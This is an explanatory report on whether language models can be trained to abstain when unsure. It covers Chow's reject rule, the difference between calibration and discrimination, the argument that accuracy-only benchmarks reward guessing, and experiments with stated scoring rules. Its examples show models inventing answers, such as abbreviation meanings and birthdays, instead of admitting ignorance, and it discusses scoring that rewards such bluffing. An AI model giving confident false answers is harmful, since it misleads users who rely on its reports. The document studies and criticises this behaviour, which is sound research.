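# Training language models to abstain: whether a principled training signal exists, and whether reforming benchmarks is enough

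## What is a calibrated abstention function?

Abstention means withholding an answer, usually with words like "I don't know". Large language models often give a specific but false answer when they should abstain, an error researchers call a hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three answered incorrectly. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A person who had never seen the abbreviation would have said so or asked where it came from.

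An abstention function is a rule that decides whether a system answers a question or abstains. It can be part of the model, as a learned tendency to write "I don't know", or a separate program that reads the model's answer and decides whether to show it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, writes it as a function r(x, y) of the question x and the model's candidate response y. A value of 1 means that the system abstains, 0 means that it returns the response, and values in between mean that it partially abstains, as in "I can't be sure, but it might be...". In this scheme, r depends on whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether answering would conflict with human values.

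The last ground differs from the other two because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the right answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates such safety refusals from epistemic abstention, in which the model lacks a reliable answer, and warns that scoring the two together in one test confounds them. The PGGB question calls for epistemic abstention, and the discussion below concerns only that kind.

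### Chow's rule

Suppose that a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. Let p be the probability of correctness, the chance that the model's best answer to the question is right. Then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

p − (1 − p)L > 0 exactly when p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold t is L/(1 + L). With no penalty, t is 0, and any chance of being right justifies an answer. With a penalty of 1, t is 0.5; with a penalty of 3, it is 0.75; and with a penalty of 9, it is 0.9. When p equals t, answering and abstaining are worth the same.

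The rule goes back to Chow's (1970) *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern recognition, the automatic sorting of inputs into classes. Chow's version counts losses instead of points. In the formulation that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a fixed smaller loss, and the classifier should reject an input when its chance of error exceeds the loss from rejecting. The points scheme above is the same problem in other units, with a rejection loss of 1 − t. Kalai and colleagues use another variant, in which errors lose no points but abstentions earn partial credit. Giving 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for errors. Only t affects the decision. Ravikumar notes that any set of three rewards can be rescaled to this form, provided that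 a right answer earns more than an abstention and an error earns no more than an abstention.

Some designers would rather not put a price on errors. They can fix the largest share of wrong answers that they will tolerate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the share of questions that the system must answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both of these formulations lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's: sort the questions by the risk of error, answer those on the safe side of a cut-off and decline the rest. (Questions that fall exactly on the cut-off may need a coin toss.)

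The standard names for the two shares are coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both for any classifier that may decline to answer. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and, if the system is good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, lowers selective risk too, so a system's performance is described by a curve of one against the other. Nobody observes p, the probability that an answer is right, directly. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the usual practice, which is to learn a confidence score that estimates p and then choose the lowest score at which the system will still answer.

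### A worked example

A model faces 100 questions. On 50 of them its best answer has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 20% chance. The penalty L is 3, so t is 0.75.

An answer earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average in the first group and 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 in the second. If the model answers everything, it can expect 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, for a score of 55 − 45 × 3 = −80. If it abstains on everything, it scores 0. If it answers only the 50 questions in the first group, it can expect 45 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 45 − 5 × 3 = 30, and no other choice of questions has a higher expected score.

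| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers out of 100 | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 100% | 45% | 55 | −80 |
| Answer only the first 50 | 50% | 10% | 45 | 30 |
| Abstain on all | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Plain accuracy, the number of right answers out of 100, ranks the policies differently. Answering everything comes first with 55, and the selective model trails with 45. This change in ranking is the main argument against using accuracy as a headline score.

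The average penalised score per question is coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × selective risk), which gives 0.5 × (1 − 4 × 0.1) = 0.3 for the selective model. A system therefore beats blanket abstention only when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. Real models can fail this condition. Ravikumar rescored published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, answered 42.7% of them correctly and 48.1% incorrectly and left the rest. It was right on 47% of the questions it attempted, so with a penalty of only 1 it scored −5.4 per 100 questions, compared with 0 for abstaining on all of them.

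A second model might give exactly the same answers to the 100 questions but be unable to tell the two groups apart. It would give every question a 55% chance of success, so each answer would score 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8 points on average. Answering 50 questions picked at random would score −40 on average, and the model's best policy would be to abstain on all 100 and score 0. Yet the model would still be calibrated, because it would report 55% confidence on every question and be right 55% of the time.

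### Calibration and discrimination

The second model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Stated confidence is the probability c that a system reports for its answer being right. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, give the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to Pr(answer is right | c = v) = v for every v between 0 and 1.

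A calibrated model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but the model can still give users wrong answers and report the same confidence for every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error. A model that is always right and always reports 0% has the largest possible error.

The second model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, define it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that reports 55% throughout gets 0.5, the same as a random ranking. A model that reports 90% for the first group and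 20% for the second gets about 0.85. It doesn't reach 1 because five of its high-confidence answers are wrong and ten of its low-confidence answers are right, as probabilities of 90% and 20% imply.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination. For example, a designer can correct an overconfident model with a formula that lowers all its scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot show that such a formula leaves selective risk unchanged at any given coverage, because the system still answers the same questions first. They also tested temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a network's raw output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and which can reorder the answers slightly. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images, temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging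 five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, helped most. These experiments used image classifiers, but the argument about order is arithmetic and also holds for language models.

Calibration still matters once t is fixed. Suppose a third model reports 99% confidence on the first 50 questions and 80% on the other 50. It ranks the questions as well as the two groups allow, but both figures exceed 0.75, so a system that uses them unadjusted answers everything and scores −80. Rescaling 99% to 90% and 80% to 20% makes the system abstain on the second 50 and raises its score to 30. Franc and colleagues make the general point that a score that orders the questions correctly is enough to build the best rule, as long as the designer can tune the cut-off on data.

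Rescaling works here because the error is in the same direction throughout. It fails when a model is overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another. If a model reports 80% confidence on history questions where it is right 60% of the time, and 70% on chemistry questions where it is right 90% of the time, no single cut-off will make it answer the chemistry questions and abstain on the history questions. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, illustrate the same problem for classifiers: Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are known exactly, but may not be when they are estimated with errors. They used a separate threshold for each class instead, which gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rejection rates on optical and radar remote-sensing images of English farmland. They tuned both rules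 on the test images, which favours the rule with more thresholds, so little can be concluded from the size of the gain, but the objection to relying on one cut-off doesn't depend on it.

A calibrated abstention function compares a calibrated estimate of p with t and allows the answer only if the estimate is higher. The second model above has such a function, but it is useless at this penalty. To be useful, the function must also separate the questions the model is likely to answer correctly from the rest.

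### The gap and its three sources

The best policy in the example scores 30. The gap is the difference between that score, which belongs to a system that answers exactly the questions on which p exceeds t, and the score that a given model obtains. It can open for three reasons:

- A wrong incentive. The model's confidence is accurate, at 90% and 20%, but its training rewarded it for right answers and charged it nothing for errors. It answers everything, scores −80, and has a gap of 110.
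- Miscalibrated confidence. The model follows the right rule with the wrong figures. The one that reported 99% and 80% also has a gap of 110. An underconfident model that reports 70% and 10% abstains throughout and has a gap of 30.
- Missing information about which answers are right. The model that reports 55% for everything has the right incentive and perfect calibration, and its gap is still 30.

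Rabanser and Papernot measure a different gap, the distance from an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. In the example, this oracle would accept the 55 right answers and make no mistakes. They attribute the gap to five sources: irreducible chance, limited model capacity, ranking errors, small samples, and practical faults such as a change in the kind of question. They also compare systems at equal coverage, which removes the effect of answering too much or too little, the main harm from a wrong incentive. The gap defined here leaves out the chance that no policy could remove, but it includes the loss from a badly placed cut-off.

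### Where training comes in

A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Later stages turn the model into an assistant. One of the main tools for this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader gives each a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by estimating which small changes to the model's internal weights would raise the average reward. Many of them compare each response's reward with a baseline. For example, Terven and colleagues use the mean reward of the other responses sampled for the same question.

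Training with the penalised score as the reward can push the model to abstain in the second group and guess in the first. Guesses in the second group average −2.2, so an abstention, which scores 0, is well above a baseline made up of guesses and becomes more likely. Guesses in the first group average 0.6, so an abstention falls below the baseline. If the reward is plain accuracy, an abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, and training never favours it over a guess. Even with the penalised score, training can affect the two groups differently only if something in the model's processing differs between them. If all 100 questions look alike to the model, the average guess scores −0.8 and training favours abstaining on all of them. Terven and colleagues make the same reservation about their own reward, which provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates p accurately.

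Changing what public tests reward most directly addresses the first source of the gap. Ravikumar calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient" in a position paper that has no experiment of its own. Would it be enough to change the main benchmarks so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention? If not, what training signal or added component would teach a model to answer only when p exceeds t?

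## Why do accuracy tests reward guessing, and what reform is proposed?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the best-known case for benchmark reform in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, released in September 2025 and published in revised form by *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining would make a language model state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true. Later training could remove this tendency, but developers judge their models by tests on which a correct guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

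In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### From writing text to recognising valid text

The mathematical part of the argument compares the task of generating text without errors with the task of deciding whether a finished text is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. They prove that a model that is bad at judging validity must make errors when it generates text, unless its probabilities depart from those of its training data.

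Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training data contain only valid texts, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Let D(x) be the probability of text x in the training distribution and Q(x) the probability that the model generates it. Now set up a sorting test. Half of its items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. A language model can serve as the sorter: label x valid if Q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. Then:

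error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the training distribution gives to texts above the cut-off and the total that the model gives them.

The proof considers the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately:

- Errors that it labels valid. Each has a probability above 1/|E| of being generated but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
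- Valid texts that it labels as errors. Twice their share of the test equals the whole probability that the training distribution gives to texts below the cut-off. The model gives the texts below the cut-off the same total probability, to within δ. The valid ones among them can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, since none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

Adding the two parts gives the bound. A single birthday shows how tight it can be. Suppose the training distribution always gives one person's true birthday, but the sample the model learned from doesn't include it, so the model gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. The 364 wrong dates are the errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every day's probability is just below that, so the sorter labels them all as errors and misclassifies half of the test. No text is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound on the error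 rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

The comparison is useful because statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala describes the theorem as a way to trace a hallucination to a cause of misclassification. A pattern may be too complex for the data, the model may be a poor fit for it, or the computation may be too hard. Letter counting illustrates a poor fit, because models like DeepSeek-V3 process text in multi-letter chunks instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one.

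### Why a calibrated text generator still errs

The bound matters only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log Q(x) over the training distribution. Suppose that the training distribution gives 60% of its probability to the texts above the cut-off and the model gives them only 50%. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor has size δ, which is 0.1 here. A model trained to a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ close to 0, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

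Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model writes certain texts, not whether its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. A model can also easily achieve it without any knowledge, since giving every text the same probability makes δ 0.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated generator abstains as often as the writers of its training data did, which has little to do with what the model itself has learned. Suppose writers call the birthday unknown in 30% of passages about an obscure person's birthday and give a date in the other 70%. For a person whose birthday it has never seen, a calibrated model will write "unknown" 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%. A model that always wrote "unknown" would make no errors, but its calibration error δ would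 be 0.7, and pretraining would push it back towards inventing dates.

So the result applies to base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that all language models inevitably hallucinate. Their counterexample is a system that answers only what it can find in a fixed database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so by the theorem it cannot be calibrated in the sense above. Vempala says that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

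### Facts that appear once

A base model's expected hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, depends on how many of those facts appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the training data, and define the singleton rate as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

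Facts the model has seen can be used to predict its errors on facts it hasn't, through an estimator from Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist writes down the species of every animal she meets. If a fifth of her entries are species she has met only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly one in five. Likewise, a large share of birthdays that appear only once in the data suggests that many more are missing from it altogether.

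The rest of the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, depends on a change in the order of events. The model's output cannot depend on an answer that was never in its data. One can therefore pretend that nature picks the missing birthdays at random after training has finished. Whatever labels the sorter has given to the possible dates, it will then be wrong half the time on average in this part of the test. Doubling a half gives 1, so the error rate is at least roughly the probability of meeting a missing fact, which the singleton rate estimates. With 99% probability:

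error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of 0 and 100 million training examples, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18%. With one million examples it gives only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains on unseen questions as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

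The singleton rate is close to 0 for facts that many texts repeat, such as the capitals of countries, so the rule sets almost no minimum on errors there, and models rarely get these facts wrong. But models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though other texts usually mention a publication several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest poor fit as the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

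Miao and Kearns tested the relation by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026). They trained very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of one-off facts from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. They also fine-tuned larger transformer models, the type used in chatbots, on short biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts were one-offs.

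Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, with a statistically significant reduction in six of the eight set-ups. This fits the theorem, in which greater miscalibration (a larger δ) permits a lower error rate. They did not try to check the inequality precisely, because effect sizes varied a lot between models and datasets. The reviewers named on the paper are "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who therefore seem to have helped review this test of their own theory.

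Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a reason to hesitate before removing rare facts from the training data. The original version of the theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for a model to say something both new and correct. In science, however, some untested ideas are more plausible than others. When they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, a higher share of one-off facts led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen before. Both the discoveries and the falsehoods come from the model's tendency to go beyond its data. An abstention function leaves that tendency in place and is meant to withhold the answers that are probably wrong.

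### Why some guess always beats abstaining

If later training could teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why models still bluff, and Kalai and colleagues blame how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the test-taker believes (Observation 1).

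In the proof, a question has a finite number n of plausible responses other than abstentions, and at least one of them is right. The test-taker may have no idea which, but the probabilities it assigns to each response being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability of 1/n or more. The expected score for giving that response equals its probability, which is above 0, while an abstention always scores 0.

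OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If the model guesses 10 September, it has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, and if it answers "I don't know", it has none. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect 10 points and 3,640 false statements, and it will rank above a model that always abstains and makes no false statements.

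The proof holds however good the model is. Kalai and colleagues stress that it also covers models that can search the web, since accuracy tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful. The proof fails for questions where "I don't know" is itself the correct answer, as it is for many questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled from a bombing, then asks who probably planted the bomb.

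Observation 1 is about scores and does not by itself explain how models behave. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claimed link is that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their benchmark results, so whatever raises those results tends to survive. A technique that reduces false answers but also loses a few lucky guesses will look worse on these benchmarks. This is plausible, and Google's and OpenAI's model reports do quote many of the same accuracy tests, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from this selection.

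### A review of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own test. Together the four contain ten different tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
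|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
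| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | Checks on each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Whether the repair passes tests | None |
| WildBench | Real requests from users | Marks from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even the exception, WildBench, may favour bluffing. Under its marking guide, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and "I don't know" fits that description fairly well. A fair response with some flaws scores 5 or 6, and the guide lists hallucinations among the possible flaws. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which is another reason to bluff.

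The review is small and more than a year old. It includes the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped updating in 2025, and leaves out most of HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues chose these leaderboards for their influence, which is reasonable for their purpose because the scores that matter are the ones developers compete on.

### Penalties that the model can see

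The proposed reform starts with deducting marks for wrong answers, as school examiners have done for decades. Indian entrance exams such as the JEE do this, and the American SAT and GRE used to. By Chow's rule, guessing under such a penalty raises the expected score only when confidence in the answer exceeds the threshold t.

Kalai and colleagues prefer the equivalent scheme that gives partial credit for abstaining, because it is easier to explain: with 75% credit, answer when you are more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the credit back into a penalty, here of 3 points. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

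Kalai and colleagues add the idea of putting the scoring rule in the question itself. They call this an open rubric, or "explicit confidence targets" in the preprint. A question might end with a note that right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The note might instead be that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess. Earlier tests with penalties mostly applied them after the model had answered, too late for it to adjust, although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge one previous project that put explicit penalties in its prompts.

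The advantage of stating the rule is easiest to see in the worked example, where the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 50.

| Policy | Score with L = 0 | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 55 | 10 | −80 |
| Always abstain on the harder half | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Read the rule, then decide | 55 | 40 | 30 |

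If the rule is hidden, a developer has to choose between the first two policies, and which is better depends on a penalty that someone else picked. Developers could argue forever about the right value of L. If the rule is open, the third policy does at least as well as the others in every column, and the exact penalties matter less, so an examiner could even choose them at random.

A model that follows the third policy for every threshold has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, which avoids awkward replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." An auditor can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing how many answers are right and wrong.

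With an open rubric, a model could also learn to guess when the instructions ask for a guess and to abstain when they don't. Students guess on tests that have no penalty for wrong answers, but in ordinary life they admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues say that current models are always in exam mode. Tests could still measure plain accuracy by setting L to 0.

### Why not simply add a hallucination test?

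Researchers have already built many tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another would change much, though they don't dispute the quality of the existing ones. They compare hallucination with some chatbots' habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test was enough to discourage that habit because dropping the word didn't lower scores on other tests, but abstaining lowers scores on every test that counts only right answers. OpenAI says a good hallucination test "has little effect" against hundreds of such tests.

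The strength of this argument depends on how people weigh the scores. In the worked example, abstaining on the harder half loses 10 points on an accuracy test and gains 110 on a test with a penalty of 3. One penalised test would outweigh as many as ten accuracy tests if developers added up the scores, but they don't, and none of the ten benchmarks in the review takes points off for errors. A new test also has no influence unless people pay attention to it, and Stanford's AI Index report for 2025, which the preprint quotes, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

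The preprint therefore proposes making open-rubric versions of tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, and persuading the main leaderboards to adopt them. It calls this a socio-technical remedy because rewriting the scoring is easy but getting competitors to agree to it is hard. In an experiment with four leading models, a simple method for withholding doubtful answers lowered ordinary accuracy but raised scores under open rubrics, so a developer would have had a reason to adopt the method only if tests used open rubrics.

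### What the proposal leaves open

The claims have become more cautious. In September 2025 OpenAI called the change in scoring "a straightforward fix". The *Nature* version says that further progress "may depend as much on what we measure as on what we build", which leaves room for better training methods and better models. Kalai and colleagues argue that better knowledge alone won't remove the need to abstain, since some questions have no answer that any model could find. They don't claim that a new scoring rule would by itself teach a model to estimate its chance of being right.

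They also admit that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. The basic theory counts a biography with forty true statements and one false one as an error like any other. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Overstating how many people a lift can carry is worse than inventing the meaning of an abbreviation.

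The most practical difficulty is that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with no stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. Such tests could also examine whether a model can judge how much an error would matter, if their designers could agree on the right penalty for each situation. Under an open rubric, the examiner makes that judgement, so a model can do well at every stated threshold without having to choose one.

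## Is benchmark reform enough by itself?

A new scoring rule can change a language model's behavior in three ways. An examiner can state the rule in the question, and a trained model may adjust to it. A developer can compare techniques by the new score and keep whichever does best. Or a developer can use the score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Benchmark reform covers the first two, but a developer could adopt a new training reward even if no public test changed.

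### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA first with no stated rule, then with notes giving the credit for abstaining, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-4.1 marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted.

They also tested a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

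The table gives points per 100 questions. The first number in each cell is the score without the check, and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
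| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With a penalty of 1 and no check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score by 20 points, GPT-5's by 13, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 3. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. At a penalty of 0, where the note included an instruction to make a best guess, Claude's accuracy rose by 9 points. Claude had left about a third of the questions unanswered without a stated rule, so a plain accuracy test had understated what it knew.

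But the models did not adjust enough. Without the check, all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, so they did worse than a program that replies "I don't know" to everything.

The rule was in the question, so ignorance of it can't explain these scores. Kalai and colleagues call the problem overconfidence, but a model could also have a fair idea of its chances of being right and fail to compare them with the threshold. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. Either way, telling a model about the new incentives doesn't make it good at abstaining if it was trained under the old ones.

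### Choosing between techniques by the new score

In the same experiment, a developer would judge the consistency check differently depending on the test. The check looks harmful on plain accuracy, where it lowers every model's score by 3 to 13 points. With a penalty of 1, it raises scores by 7 to 23 points when the rule is hidden and by 3 to 12 points when the rule is stated.

The hidden-rule scores also show that the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions, but removed 10 right answers. For GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. A penalty of somewhat more than half a point per wrong answer would have made the check worthwhile for all four models. A reformed benchmark would therefore not need to penalize errors heavily to change a developer's decision about this technique.

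The check worked less well on Claude, whose wrong answers fell only from 30 to 20. A consistency check does not catch a mistake that the model repeats.

Kalai and colleagues emphasise that when the rule is stated, the check helps at every penalty, including 0. But abstaining is pointless at a penalty of 0, so there they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether the two agreed. The gain of one or two points therefore comes from a second attempt at the question. The result still fairly illustrates their argument, because only a system given the rule can choose the right method. However, a developer who cared only about accuracy could pick the better of two answers under the old tests too.

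A comparison of two OpenAI models shows the same conflict between scores. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, Kalai and colleagues found the following:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

An accuracy leaderboard ranks o4-mini above the more cautious GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. When the question included a rule that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

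GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but gained only about 6 right answers, a success rate of roughly 9%. Without that instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Even so, its score was below 0 when each wrong answer lost 1 point, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

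### A penalised test in public use

Experiments with incentives don't show how developers respond to a real test. The best place to look for that is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, two months after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites that preprint as a reason for penalising errors.

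The original test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and kept the ones that leading models found difficult. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools. The score is:

100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

Wrong answers incur a penalty of 1, and partly right answers score 0, like abstentions. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

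At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and a system that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 405B beat several newer models with stronger general abilities. The low scores partly reflect the choice of hard questions, but every model could have avoided a negative score by abstaining.

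Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's ranking in March 2026 with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led it in early September with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy and released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

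Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which shows where the gains came from. Gemini 4 Carbon's row is calculated from its score and its 11% hallucination rate. The last column rescores the same answers with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Standings from | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
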